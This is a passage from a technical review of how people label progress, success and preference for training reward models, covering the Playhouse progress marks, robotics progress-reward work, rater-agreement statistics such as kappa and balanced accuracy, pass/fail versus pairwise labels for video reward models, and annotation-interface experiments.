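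Training on the marks improved the agent, but that doesn't show how accurate the marks were. In *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, a survey of reward models that track progress, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) caution that a better policy doesn't prove the reward is faithful, because the result also depends on how the policy explores and how the environment works. In a companion study, *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* (2022), raters reached close to 90% balanced accuracy, but each placed only one success-or-failure mark per clip, which is a different task from finding every step forward and every mistake in five minutes of video.

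The study also never varied the interface, the instructions or the amount of error in the marks, so other projects can't learn from it whether slower playback would catch more drops, or whether half as many careful marks would have worked as well. The comparison with the model that predicted marks directly tests two uses of the labels rather than two ways of collecting them.

Abramson and colleagues acknowledge that weighting all marks equally is a limitation. Entering the bedroom counts as much as placing the duck on the shelf. Suppose the agent delivers the duck but knocks over a lamp on the way. The marks show that one event was good and the other bad, but not whether delivering the duck outweighed knocking over the lamp. The loss ignores every pair that spans both events, so that episode provides no evidence about the trade-off. A rater could easily have judged it, but the interface had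 no way to record that judgment.

They also suspect that raters favour short-term progress because it is easier to judge. An agent might then avoid a step that raters often mark as a mistake, even when the task requires it. For example, if the shelf is full, the agent has to take something off before the duck will fit, but a rater skimming the video may see only that the agent is holding the wrong object. The training settings also favour short-term progress, because each reward counts for 4% less with every step of delay. A reward 17 steps away therefore counts for about half as much as an immediate one.

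The gains were smaller for language than for movement, but other parts of the training also favoured movement. The replayed setters couldn't hold a conversation, and the team gave updates to the agent's speech a fifth of the weight of updates to its movement. The smaller gains therefore don't show that the marks on speech were worse. The rule for marking speech was much clearer, but the study didn't compare the reliability of the two kinds of mark.

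### Progress labels since 2022

More recent work has applied the same idea to robots, often with far fewer human labels. In Zhang and colleagues' survey, the most common automatic substitute for these labels is elapsed time, so a frame 60% of the way through a successful demonstration gets a progress value of 0.6. This needs no raters, but the value rises even while the robot stands still or drops things.

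*Event2Reward* (Nie, Fan and colleagues, 2026) adds human labels where elapsed time is a poor measure of progress, marking when progress stalls, falls or recovers. If a robot drops a cup and picks it up again, training pushes the scores in between below both the score before the drop and the score after the recovery. Stalls have their own label because a blank stretch could otherwise mean either that nothing changed or that nobody noticed a change. Elapsed time in successful demonstrations sets the overall scale of the scores.

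They also checked their labels more thoroughly than the Playhouse team reports doing. A language model proposed the events, and people labelled each retained recording without seeing the model's answers. A third party resolved disagreements, and auditors checked a sample of the cases where model and rater agreed. On 8,146 recordings, the model and the human raters chose the same main category 87.56% of the time. This figure doesn't measure how often two people would agree, or whether they would place an event at the same moment.

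After 30 minutes of training on real robots, Nie and colleagues' method reached a 60.0% success rate on three precise insertion tasks, compared with 23.3% for a reward given only for success and 37.8% for the best competing reward model. In a separate test, policies learned better when they combined elapsed time with comparisons within an episode than with preferences between whole episodes. This supports the Playhouse team's decision to compare moments within one recording, although the test covered only four simulated tasks.

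In *ARM*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) also make raters state when nothing happens, by having them label each short interval as progressing, regressing or stagnant. In a study with five raters, each could label 250 samples in an eight-hour shift, compared with 100 when they had to find the exact boundaries between subtasks. Mao, Yu and colleagues claim high consistency between raters, but for this study they report speeds and example curves, not an agreement statistic.

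On a towel-folding task, a policy trained with these labels succeeded 92.3% of the time, compared with 78.5% for SARM, an earlier method based on subtask boundaries. The two methods also used different reward models, so the labels may not explain the whole gap. Changing how the policy used the reward raised the success rate from 92.3% to 99.4%.

Binary progress marks give the direction of a change but not its size, which becomes a problem when a project adds them up. Cao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Grana*, illustrate this with a robot that drops a screw after finishing six of the nine steps in assembling a model aeroplane. Adding up small negative changes leaves the progress curve close to its value before the screw fell. Using only the quality of the current action reduces progress to zero, ignoring the six finished steps.

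They solve this by having raters mark where each subtask ends and any stretches of poor or failed execution. Progress is the number of completed subtasks plus the fraction of the current one that is done, divided by the total number of subtasks. Halfway through the seventh subtask, progress is 6.5/9, and dropping the screw returns it to 6/9. The completed subtasks limit how much a mark can change the progress value. This method requires a known list of subtasks, which the Playhouse's free-form requests didn't have.

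Cao and colleagues compared four ways of labelling 100 recordings, using 12 raters. Two reviewers checked whether each set of labels followed the instructions.

| What raters provided | Accepted without revision | Minutes per minute of video |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical progress scores | 76% | 2.6 |
| Quality of execution only | 90% | 1.4 |
| Subtask boundaries only | 96% | 1.1 |
| Boundaries and quality | 90% | 1.5 |

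Marking events was faster than giving scores, and reviewers accepted more of the labels. But reviewers checked only whether raters followed the rules, so their acceptance doesn't show whether two raters would produce the same curve.

To test the labels themselves, Cao and colleagues trained an existing reward model once on its original targets and once on their own. On the aeroplane task, the model ranked better execution above worse 83.8% of the time with the new targets, up from 63.9%. There is less evidence from trained policies. In the first round on that task, weighting the training data by predicted progress raised success from five of 12 trials (42%) to seven of 12 (58%).

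Progress labels can also help select which recordings to train on. In *HELP*, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a model to cut a robot's recordings into segments of progress, idling, failure and recovery, and keep only the useful ones for training. With the same number of human corrections, adding these segments made the gain in success rate 1.5 to 3 times as large. The comparison group received no extra robot data, so the result combines the benefits of better selection and more data.

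Other projects have replaced raters almost entirely. *ProcVLM* (2026) describes using vision-language models to divide robot videos into subtasks and label every frame. *RARM* (2026) describes a reward model that needs only one successful demonstration of a new task and no reward labels for that task. *RARM* also warns that existing progress models can give high rewards to states that look right but are physically wrong. The duck behind the shelf would be an example. A model that labels millions of frames could repeat that mistake far more often than five raters watching one recording.

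## How accurately people mark events in recorded behaviour

The Playhouse team didn't report how well raters agreed on the marks used for training. DeepMind checked its raters in two related studies, but in both, the rater gave only one verdict per recording.

### One verdict per episode

*Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020) describes agents in the Playroom, an earlier version of the Playhouse. Each episode contained one instruction or question and lasted 55 seconds on average. Raters could skip back and forth through the recording. They judged each episode successful or unsuccessful and, if successful, marked when success first occurred.

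DeepMind collected several labels for some episodes and treated the majority as correct, counting ties as unsuccessful. Individual labels matched the majority 87.56% of the time when raters judged human solvers and 91.88% of the time when they judged human setters. Raters judging a setter only had to decide whether the instruction suited the prompt and the objects in the room, which probably leaves less to interpret than whether a cup is "near" someone. The researchers didn't try to separate differences of opinion from misreading and inattention.

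If every episode had two or three labels, these majority figures imply that two raters would agree about 75% of the time for solvers and 84% for setters. How far 75% exceeds chance agreement depends on how often people failed. If failures made up 20% of the labels, Fleiss' kappa would be only 0.22. DeepMind found similar match rates on agents' episodes, where success and failure were more evenly mixed. Its best agent succeeded 57% of the time, and at that rate 75% agreement gives a kappa of about 0.49.

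The human solver episodes with several labels may also have been unusual. Every label that differs from the majority is either a failure label or a success label in an episode with at least as many failure labels. At least 12.4% of the labels in this group must therefore have been failures, compared with 6.7% across people's instruction-following episodes.

### Balanced accuracy

A rater who passed every one of those instruction-following episodes would match 93.27% of the labels without spotting a single failure. For this reason DeepMind used balanced accuracy to score the models it trained to predict raters' verdicts:

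balanced accuracy = (share of successes labelled correctly + share of failures labelled correctly) / 2

A rater who passes every episode has a balanced accuracy of (100% + 0%) / 2 = 50%. A rater who recognises 99% of successes and 40% of failures would be right on 95% of such episodes, but their balanced accuracy would be 69.5%.

In the 2022 study *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents*, an agent took over partway through a recorded interaction, and the rater placed a single mark at the agent's success or failure, whichever came first. DeepMind mixed in reference episodes with known labels, and raters reached close to 90% balanced accuracy on them.

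People mark events accurately enough to rank agents. Suppose raters are right on 90% of successes and 90% of failures. An agent that succeeds 60% of the time will score 58%, and one that succeeds 80% of the time will score 74%. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 16, but the order stays the same. DeepMind's scores, each based on 1,600 recordings, had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the results of live sessions between people and agents.

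Individual labels are less reliable. Human players scored about 73% on the same test. If raters were 90% accurate on both successes and failures, the true success rate would be about 79%. Raters would have marked a tenth of those successes as failures, or 7.9% of all attempts. Since they marked 27% of attempts as failures, about 29% of the failure labels would be wrong.

### Why raters failed successful attempts

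DeepMind's researchers found a similar figure in their own audit. They reviewed 100 randomly chosen human attempts that raters had marked as failures, and attributed 41 of those failures to rater error.

| Source | Reason for the failure label | Episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Player | Made no attempt at the task | 25 |
| Player | Was clumsy or inattentive | 19 |
| Player | Ran out of time | 13 |
| Player | Could not control the avatar | 2 |
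| Rater | Applied the criteria too strictly | 15 |
| Rater | Faced an ambiguous case | 15 |
| Rater | Marked a success as a failure by mistake | 11 |

Only the last 11 are wrong signs that a second and third rater would usually outvote. The strict raters failed players for typing an unnecessary chat message, or for building a row with the potted plants on their sides. The instructions have to specify whether a fallen plant counts. Most of the ambiguous cases involved colours, such as shades of pink and off-white, or the number of objects in a room where some were out of sight. The simulator's record would show how many objects there were, but not whether people would call a shade pink.

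The researchers sampled only failure labels, so the audit can't show how often raters passed attempts that had failed.

*Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* reports that raters also sometimes put the mark at the wrong time, but the audit has no category for this. The right time would be hard to identify for many of these failures, because in 38 of the 100 episodes the player did nothing or ran out of time, so there was no wrong action to mark.

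### Verdicts on generated robot video

Robotics researchers now also ask people to judge videos generated by world models, which predict what will follow from a robot's action. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) examines models that show the robot succeeding when the real action failed. For the study, three volunteers from outside the project each judged 40 generated clips as successful, failed or unclear, without seeing the real outcomes. Thirty of the clips came from actions that had failed, half of them generated by an existing model and half by a repaired one.

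None of the three volunteers saw a success in the repaired model's 15 clips. They counted 8, 7 and 8 successes in the existing model's 15 clips, and a majority judged 8 of those clips successful. These similar totals suggest close agreement but don't establish it, because the same numbers would result whether the volunteers split on one clip or on all 15. Measuring their agreement requires comparing their verdicts clip by clip.

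Human judgment still changed the result substantially, because an automatic measure had classed 13 of the 15 clips as successes. No volunteer chose "unclear", possibly because the clips were easy to read or because the volunteers felt they ought to decide.

### From one verdict to fourteen marks

A rater who gives a single verdict on a recording knows what to look for and has to answer. Often the rater can skip to the end and check the outcome, such as whether the duck is on the shelf. The raters who placed about 14 marks per Playhouse episode also had to find events that left no trace in the final frame.

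Even if 90% accuracy carried over to each event and errors were independent, a rater would get all 14 events right in only 23% of episodes. Free marks can also be wrong in more ways than a verdict can. Suppose a rater notices 80% of events, gives 95% of those the right sign, and places 90% of the correctly signed marks close enough to the right moment. Only 68% of events would then have a correct mark, and the rater might also mark events that didn't happen.

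Balanced accuracy doesn't transfer well to marking events in a recording. A project could calculate it over one-second slices, treating seconds without an event as the second class. But a rater who finds all 14 events in a 300-second recording and adds 14 false marks would be right on every slice with an event and on 272 of the 286 without one. The rater's balanced accuracy would be 97.6%, although half of the marks are false. Precision and recall within a tolerance window would reveal the false marks.

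### Late presses and early reactions

Timing is hardest when people give feedback live. *Uni-RLHF* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) describes TAMER and COACH as two families of methods that train agents on right-or-wrong signals for individual steps. In TAMER, a person watches the agent and presses a button. The press comes late because the person has to notice the event, judge it and move a finger. The Playroom agents chose 15 actions a second, so a press one second late would come 15 actions after the one that prompted it.

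Methods that use live feedback therefore have to assign each press to an earlier moment. The simplest is to shift every press back by a fixed delay. Another is to spread the credit over several earlier steps, with more weight on the more likely delays. Spreading the credit reduces the damage from a wrong guess about the delay, but also credits some actions that had nothing to do with the press.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, show that delays can vary widely. They filmed the faces of 17 people watching a simulated taxi, which earned money by picking up passengers and lost it by hitting roadblocks and parked cars. The viewers' pay depended on the taxi's earnings. Two of the researchers then watched the recordings without seeing the game and marked when each smile, frown, nod or other gesture began and ended.

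Reactions tended to begin between 2.8 seconds before an event and 3.6 seconds after it. For some gestures, such as frowns and nods, the most common delay was about 1.5 seconds. Viewers can react early because they can see the taxi heading for a parked car. Shifting every reaction back by 1.5 seconds would correct the timing of a typical frown but move an early reaction further from its event.

The whole window is 6.4 seconds wide. If 14 events fell at random in a five-minute episode, a window around one of them would contain another about a quarter of the time. A method that used only timing couldn't tell which of the two the person had reacted to. In practice events often cluster, as when a robot drops something and immediately picks it up, so such confusion would be more common than that.

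These figures can't be applied directly to button presses. Facial reactions are less deliberate, and Cui and colleagues didn't measure how consistently the two researchers marked them, so some of the spread may come from inconsistent marking. Their best prediction model used no video from before the event, which suggests the early reactions added little, at least with such a small dataset.

Offline scrubbing removes most of the reaction delay, because the rater can pause and go back to the exact frame. It also lets raters use hindsight. For example, a rater who realises that the agent has gone to the wrong room only when it picks up the wrong object can go back and mark the wrong turn.

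Two offline raters can mark the same event several seconds apart without either being slow, if one clicks on the grasp and the other on the lift. When an agent wanders, there may be no single moment when the wandering became a mistake. The instruction to mark the first instance of success narrows the choice if raters agree on what success looks like. Neither DeepMind evaluation paper reports how closely raters agreed on the time, although the 2022 study used the marked times to compare how quickly agents finished their tasks.

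### Drawing progress as a curve

Raters can draw progress as a continuous curve instead of marking separate moments. In *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning* (Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo et al., 2019), raters scrub through a robot video while tracing a curve between 0 and 1 that shows how close the robot is to finishing the task. They use a green band at the top of the scale only for frames in which the robot has achieved the goal. One person can label hundreds of frames a minute this way.

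Cabi and colleagues found that raters largely agreed on which moments in an episode were better than others, but often disagreed on the scale. One rater might draw a successful grasp as a rise from 0.2 to 0.5, and another as a rise from 0.1 to 0.25. Training a model to reproduce these exact values would teach it the raters' drawing habits, so the team trained it to rank frames within an episode. A second loss term trained it to separate successful from unsuccessful frames.

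Differences in scale can still affect the data, because the loss uses a pair of frames only if their sketched values differ by more than 0.2. It would include the first rater's grasp and ignore the second's, although both drew progress. A rater who uses a narrow range therefore contributes less to the reward model.

A curve gives every frame a value, so it can show that a fall lost more progress than a wobble, which binary marks can't. Raters can still miss events, though. A rater who skims past a drop will draw a smooth line through it, and that line will look the same as one drawn carefully.

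In early rounds, the trained robots often behaved in ways that the reward model mistakenly scored highly. People then sketched rewards for episodes showing that behaviour, and the team retrained the model, usually two or three times per task. Watching what the robot had learned revealed faults that checking the original sketches might have missed.

Cabi and colleagues say the method suits tasks in which people can reliably compare two moments. It is a poor fit for any task where the right speed matters, and for walking, because walking repeats the same positions.

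### Choosing key moments and preparing the raters

*Uni-RLHF* is a labelling platform with a public collection of human feedback on games, simulated robots and driving. It offers five ways to respond to a recording:

- compare two clips, with an option to call them equal
- compare two clips on several named qualities, such as speed and stride
- rate one clip, for example as good, average or bad
- outline the objects that matter in the picture
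- mark the key moments, called keypoints

Keypoints most resemble progress marks, but they are not marked as positive or negative, and training uses them differently. In a maze, a rater might mark the moments when the agent picks up a key and opens a door. A model learns to predict the nearest keypoint from the agent's current situation, and the policy receives that prediction as an extra input that hints at where to go next. Raters mark failures only if they think them important enough.

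The keypoint instructions are also so loose that two attentive raters could easily choose different moments. Raters are asked to mark frames with important information or significant changes of scene. The examples include a person appearing and the camera switching, neither of which helps with the maze tasks that the instructions accompany.

Yuan and colleagues took more care in collecting comparisons. They hired about 100 crowd workers with no background in robotics or reinforcement learning. For each task, the researchers labelled five examples and explained their reasoning. Under the rules for a simulated walking robot, for example, a robot about to fall is worse than one walking normally, even if it has travelled further. During labelling, the team mixed in items with expert labels, discarded labels that fell below an accuracy threshold, and revised the task descriptions when problems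 came up.

The test of these steps used one driving task, in which a car turns at an intersection. Experts labelled 300 items, and crowd raters produced five sets of labels, each covering 100 items, across three conditions. Accuracy rose when raters saw the worked examples as well as the task description, and rose again with the filter, reaching 98% agreement with the experts.

The 98% figure covers only the labels that passed the filter, so it doesn't show how accurate the raters were before filtering. The task also had unusually clear rules. A car that reached the finish beat one that didn't, a car that avoided a collision beat one that crashed, and otherwise the faster car won. Another of the platform's tasks, judging whether a walking robot looks human, leaves much more room for opinion.

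For the Atari games, the team also asked raters to play for at least ten minutes before labelling. Someone who has played *Breakout* will know why it's worth knocking a hole through the wall, which a newcomer might not see in a short clip. In all five games, agents trained on the crowd's comparisons scored higher on average than agents trained on automatic comparisons based on the game's own rewards. The difference was smaller than the variation between training runs in three of the games, but in *Breakout* the crowd-trained agents averaged 33.5 and the others 3.0. The team asked every Atari rater to play, so the experiment can't show whether playing improved the labels.

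## Pass/fail labels, rating scales and pairwise choices compared on video

As with the text projects, agreement figures from separate video projects can't show which question format gives the most consistent labels. A better test is to give the same people both formats, as *SoliReward* (Lian, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) did while training reward models for text-to-video systems.

Five raters labelled a subset of the project's videos in both formats. They compared videos in pairs, and they also gave single videos pass/fail labels on one criterion at a time, such as whether bodies and objects keep a plausible shape, whether things move as physics requires, or whether the video matches its prompt.

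| Format | Raw agreement | Fleiss' kappa | Krippendorff's alpha | Implied chance agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail | 77.3% | 0.49 | 0.49 | 55% |
| Pairwise comparison | 54.7% | 0.35 | 0.35 | 30% |

The last column comes from solving the kappa formula for chance agreement, which gives (Ao − κ) / (1 − κ). For pass/fail labels that is (0.773 − 0.493) / (1 − 0.493), or about 0.55. The 23-point gap in raw agreement is misleading because chance agreement is 25 points higher for pass/fail than for pairwise labels. Pairwise labels beat chance by slightly more points (24 against 22), but the maximum possible was 70 points for pairwise and only 45 for pass/fail. Kappa divides the points above chance by that maximum, and pass/fail still scores 0.14 higher.

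Part of the remaining gap may come from the answers raters could choose in the pairwise task. With three options, chance agreement can't fall below a third, so chance agreement of 30% means there were at least four, which might have included degrees of preference or two kinds of tie. Kappa counts every mismatch equally, so if one rater chose "slightly better" and another "much better" for the same video, they would count as disagreeing even though they picked the same winner.

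The test was also small, with about 75 pass/fail items and 60 pairs. These counts are inferred from the gap between alpha and kappa, which here comes only from a small-sample correction. With so few items, either kappa could easily be off by 0.1, so chance could explain much of the difference between them.

The mix of videos also affects which method produces more agreement, with obvious failures favouring pass/fail labels and borderline videos favouring comparisons. If two videos both show a dancer with three arms, every rater will fail both but may struggle to say which is better. If both videos are borderline and one is visibly a little better, raters may split on pass/fail but agree on the comparison.

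Lian and colleagues tested one team's raters with one set of instructions and didn't check either format against reference labels. Their result is modest evidence that pass/fail labels are more consistent, but no evidence that they are more accurate. Both kappas fall well below the 0.67 that Krippendorff requires for even tentative conclusions.

### Rating scales and checklists

Lian and colleagues argue that rating scales are unreliable because raters can't agree on where a 3 becomes a 4. For *VideoScore* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), 20 raters scored 33,600 generated videos as bad, average or good on five qualities. Lian and colleagues cite a kappa below 0.1 from a 100-video trial of this scoring as evidence, but only two of the trial's five kappas were that low.

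| Quality | Raw match | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Visual quality | 78.7% | 0.09 |
| Consistency over time | 69.9% | 0.56 |
| Amount of movement | 91.3% | 0.57 |
| Match with the prompt | 57.0% | 0.13 |
| Factual consistency | 72.7% | −0.09 |

For visual quality and factual consistency, raters agreed on most videos, but their agreement was no better than chance, or barely better. The figures imply that a single score made up roughly 85% of the ratings for each quality, though this is only an estimate because the published numbers for consistency over time don't quite fit the kappa formula. This suggests that the low kappas come more from the prevalence problem described earlier than from a blurred boundary between neighbouring scores, and a pass/fail question could have had the same problem on these videos. The low kappa for matching the prompt is better evidence of real disagreement,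 since raters gave the same score only 57% of the time.

In another trial, on 30 videos, the five kappas ranged from 0.27 to 0.49. He et al. describe agreement of around 0.4 or 0.5 as enough to go ahead, a description that fits this trial better than the larger one. During the main work, the team found through random checks that several raters were too lenient, and corrected their standards.

Scales can also produce much higher agreement. In *VideoScore2* (2025), raters scored videos from 1 to 5 on three qualities and justified each score with a short comment. They had first practised on pilot rounds of 30 to 50 videos, with feedback from reviewers. In two trials of 30 videos, alpha ranged from 0.78 to 0.92. If this version of alpha counted near misses as partial agreement, as is usual for numerical scores, it isn't comparable with the kappas above. Still, all the raters' scores fell within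 one point of each other on at least 80% of the videos.

*VisionReward* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) replaced the scale with a checklist of 64 yes/no questions per video. The instructions gave more than ten examples for each judgment, and raters' answers were consistent 89.3% of the time. That figure isn't corrected for chance. With the correction, it would be a kappa of 0.79 if half the answers to a question were yes, but only 0.41 if 90% of the answers were the same. The answers seem to have been lopsided, since the team collected about two million on video but had fewer than 90,000 for training after balancing the yes and no answers to each question.

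The agreement figure may also be higher because the team split graded options into a series of yes/no questions. Suppose a quality has five levels, and raters answer four questions, one for each level above the lowest, on whether the video reaches it. Two raters who always choose neighbouring levels would never agree on the level, but they would give the same answer to three of the four questions, which is 75% agreement.

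Xu and colleagues collected pairwise preferences on 1,795 pairs of videos and used them to fit a weight for each checklist question, because the checklist alone doesn't show how much each answer matters. The reward is the sum of the weights of the questions answered yes.

### Turning passes and fails into training pairs

A reward model can be a classifier trained to predict pass/fail labels. Lian and colleagues instead turned the labels into pairs to use the Bradley-Terry model. They counted any video that passed a criterion as better than any video that failed it, even if the two came from different prompts. In their tests, a model trained on these pairs with a tie rule reached 78.5% accuracy, compared with 76.0% for a plain classifier.

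Pairing across prompts lets the project use prompts for which it has only one video, but the paired videos may then have different subjects. If videos of gymnasts fail more often than videos of landscapes, the model can lower its loss by giving all landscapes higher scores. Pairing within prompts guards against this because both videos share a subject. In practice, the two methods gave almost the same accuracy. On videos from generators that the model hadn't seen in training, accuracy for body shape and physics was 79.5% with pairing across prompts and 79.2% with pairing within prompts.

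Label errors carry over into the pairs. If raters are equally accurate and make independent mistakes, 77% agreement implies that each is right about 87% of the time. The implied chance agreement shows that about two-thirds of the labels in the test gave the same answer. Under these assumptions, about 28% of the labels with the rarer answer are wrong, compared with 5% of those with the more common answer.

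If the training labels are equally accurate, about 68% of pass–fail pairs are in the right order and fewer than 2% are reversed. In the other 30%, both videos deserve the same label. Those pairs mostly cancel out if the errors are random, and the overall loss of signal is the same as in pairwise comparisons with 17% of the labels flipped.

The ordinary loss says nothing about how two passing videos should score relative to each other. A reward model might give very high scores to passing videos that share some irrelevant feature, such as a blurred background, and the generator would then learn to blur backgrounds. To prevent this, Lian and colleagues also train on pairs of passing videos and treat them as ties. With d for the difference between the two scores, the losses are:

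- Pass against fail: −ln σ(d), where d is the pass's score minus the fail's
- Pass against pass: −½ ln σ(d) − ½ ln σ(−d)

The second loss is 0.69 when the scores are equal, 0.81 when they differ by 1 point and 1.55 when they differ by 3, so training pulls the scores of passing videos together. For small differences, this loss behaves like the Playhouse penalty on unmarked stretches, with C equal to 1/8.

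Two failing videos don't count as a tie, because one may have a slightly bent finger and the other a melting face. Adding 150,000 such pairs, with a loss that models ties as a separate outcome, gave worse results.

| Pairs used in training | Reward model accuracy | Human Fidelity score of the trained generator |
|---|---|---|
| Pass–fail | 77.6% | 0.869 |
| Pass–fail and pass–pass | 78.3% | 0.900 |
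| Pass–fail, pass–pass and fail–fail | 77.8% | 0.870 |

Before this training, the generator scored 0.843 on Human Fidelity, an automatic measure of how well a video depicts people. The pass–pass ties barely changed the reward model's accuracy but clearly raised the generator's score. Most of the gain came from one of the score's three parts, which measures whether a person keeps the same identity throughout the video, while the anatomy part hardly changed. The ties also helped with a second reward model design, so the gain is less likely to be the result of a lucky training run.

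### What a pass leaves out

Treating two passes as equal makes sense only for some criteria. Lian and colleagues suggest asking whether two videos that both pass have the same or nearly the same underlying quality. If the criterion is that a hand has five fingers, two passes are equivalent. But if a pass on beauty means only that a video is attractive enough, one passing video can be much better than another, and labeling them a tie would teach the model to ignore the difference.

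Raters can also place the pass mark differently. Suppose two raters rank every video in the same order, but one passes the best 40% and the other the best 60%. They disagree on a fifth of the videos, which gives a kappa of about 0.6, although they would agree on every pairwise comparison. If the project pairs the lenient rater's passes with the strict rater's fails, one pair in 18 will be in the wrong order. Pairing each rater's passes only with the same rater's fails would avoid these reversals without extra labelling.

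Pass/fail labels also distinguish fewer videos as generators improve. *WorldPhy* (Chu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tests video generators on robot tasks, using seven yes/no criteria and a reward model trained on human labels. One leading generator, Kling 3.0, met the criterion for plausible joints 99.7% of the time, so two of its videos chosen at random would receive different labels on that criterion in fewer than 1% of cases. It met the criterion for contact between robot and object 85% of the time, so those labels would differ in about a quarter of cases.

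### Making raters account for a fail

Four people with robotics experience labeled about 2,000 generated videos for *WorldPhy*, judging them on six physical criteria and on whether the robot followed its instruction. The physical criteria describe specific faults. The contact criterion, for example, covers an object that rises while the gripper closes on empty space, or that follows the gripper across a gap after release.

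A fault like this can be brief and occupy only a small part of the frame, so a fail label without an explanation is hard to check. Asking raters to explain every fail would have taken too long. Chu and colleagues instead gave the videos and labels to a language model, GPT-6 Astra, which wrote a reason for each fail. When the model couldn't explain a fail, raters watched the video again. If they still saw a violation, they described it briefly and gave an approximate time, and the model rewrote the reason. Raters then checked the reasons and discarded incorrect items, which left more than 12,000 of about 14,000 labels.

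This procedure checks fails more thoroughly than passes, because a rater who imagines a fault may have to look again but nothing prompts a rater who misses one to do so. The remaining errors should therefore mostly favour the generator, as with missed marks in the Playhouse. A language model might also write a convincing reason for a fault that isn't there. The human check of the reasons guards against this only if raters go back to the video instead of just judging whether the text sounds plausible. Mixing in some passes for a second viewing would show how many faults raters missed in the first.

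### Ratings that become comparisons

Some projects collect ratings and calculate the pairwise result from them. Cheng and colleagues showed raters two videos generated from the same prompt and had them score each video from 1 to 3 on its match with the prompt, its motion and its visual quality. The first two scores counted double. The video with the higher total won, unless the totals differed by 1 point or less, which counted as a tie.

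Suppose one video scores 3, 2 and 2, for a total of 12, and the other scores 2, 2 and 3, for a total of 11. The pair counts as a tie despite the one-point difference. A one-step lead in motion alone decides the result, but a one-step lead in visual quality alone does not. Whoever sets the weights makes this trade-off once, for all pairs, whereas in an ordinary comparison each rater makes it separately.

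This method removes some differences in leniency. If a lenient rater scores both videos one step higher on everything, the winner stays the same. The method doesn't help when that rater has already given one of the videos the top score. In *WorldReasonBench*, Wu, Cui and colleagues (2026) also derive about 6,000 preferences from 1-to-5 ratings by 15 trained raters. They first combine the ratings into a weighted score for each video, and call a pair a tie if the scores differ by less than 0.1.

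Cheng and colleagues measured their kappa of 0.68 on a random sample of 1,000 pairs, after raters had completed repeated practice rounds. They also made 5% of the pairs check items and discarded all the data from any rater who failed them. They set aside pairs with severe flaws, such as black screens, and pairs in which neither video was at least acceptable on all three qualities. For 17,000 of the 64,390 pairs in the training set, a rule rather than a human rater chose the winner, for instance by always preferring real video to generated video.

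The tie rule in this project differs from the one in *SoliReward*. With d again for the difference in scores, the probability that A wins is:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + k × e^(−d))

With the constant k set to 5, two videos with equal scores each win with probability 1/6, and they tie with probability 2/3. When the scores differ by 3 points, the higher-scoring video wins 80% of the time and ties 19% of the time. The model therefore learns from ties without treating a tie as half a win for each video.

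Collecting several ratings per video also shows where raters disagree. *Aligning Human Sense* (Zhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) used a public dataset with four ratings of each video. It counted a video's ratings as consistent if three matched and the fourth was within 1 point of them. By this standard, 29% of the videos had inconsistent ratings for whether the action matched the prompt, and 43% had inconsistent ratings for motion quality.

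They trained a scoring model on the consistent videos and replaced the other videos' scores with its predictions. A reward model trained on the adjusted scores predicted human preferences slightly better. On pairs with a clear winner, its accuracy rose from 80.3% to 83.3% for action and from 86.4% to 87.9% for motion. But the test set had only about 100 pairs, and these gains amount to two more correct pairs for action and one for motion. The scoring model also learned only from videos that people agreed on, so its scores for the rest may hide real disagreement.

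The same project found that as ratings became noisier, training on pairs built from them lost more accuracy than training on each video's own score. One wrong rating can reverse a video's order in many pairs. Comparisons built from pass/fail labels may have the same problem.

### Leaving out the hard pairs

*UVE* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used pairwise comparisons to avoid the inconsistent standards that people apply when rating one video at a time, the opposite of the reasoning in *SoliReward*. Raters could prefer either video, call both good or call both bad. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.803, more than twice the pairwise figure in *SoliReward*.

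The raters, who were the paper's own authors, discarded any pair they did not feel confident labelling. Three other people then labelled a random sample of the remaining pairs, 50 for each of 15 qualities. The kappa covers their labels together with the originals, so it measures agreement on pairs that at least one expert had found easy.

Discarding hard pairs can raise kappa a great deal. Suppose raters reach 0.80 on clear pairs and guess on hard ones, choosing each answer as often as they do overall. Kappa for the full set is then 0.80 multiplied by the share of clear pairs. That gives 0.48 if 40% of the pairs are hard, and 0.35, the figure from *SoliReward*, if 56% are. The choice of pairs, rather than the raters or the format, could therefore explain the whole difference between the two projects.

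The high kappa suggests that the authors' confidence was a good guide to whether other people would agree with them. Clear answers are also useful in a benchmark such as *UVE*, which tests how well automatic judges match people. But a judge that scores well on these pairs may still do badly on close ones. During training, a generator often produces several videos of similar quality for the same prompt, and the reward model has to rank them. If it was trained only on clear pairs, it has had no examples of such close comparisons. Having several people label a random sample of the discarded pairs would show whether their choices reflect a weak shared preference that the model could learn, or only guesses.

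## Experiments on annotation interfaces and rater instructions

A project with unreliable labels can look for better raters, or it can change the annotation interface or instructions. Experiments that vary the interface or instructions while keeping the items fixed show how much these changes can improve the labels.

### Splitting long answers into claims

A rater comparing two long chatbot answers has to read both, remember what each covers and work out where they differ. Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *DxHF*, built an interface that does part of this work. GPT-4 splits each sentence into claims that each hold one piece of information, so a sentence about someone who wrote and directed two films becomes one claim about writing and another about directing. A second model scores each claim from 0 to 1 for relevance to the conversation, and the interface shows less relevant claims in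 paler grey. Lines with keywords connect similar claims in the two answers. The full text stays available beside the claims.

In the test, 160 native English speakers from Prolific each judged five pairs of answers on this screen and five on an ordinary side-by-side screen, choosing the more helpful answer each time. Their choices matched the reference labels 66.3% of the time with the claims and 61.6% without them, a gain of 4.7 percentage points (which the paper gives as 4.7%). Judgments took 18 seconds longer on average with the new screen.

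The extra time could be worthwhile. A label with flip rate ε is worth about (1 − 2ε)² of a clean label (see the section on theory). Moving from 61.6% to 66.3% nearly doubles that value, because both figures are so close to 50%. By this measure, the new screen is worth using if an ordinary judgment takes more than about 19 seconds. But the p-value was 0.03, so the data are also compatible with a true gain of only one point. In that case each label would be worth 18% more, and the new screen would be worth using only if an ordinary judgment took more than about 100 seconds.

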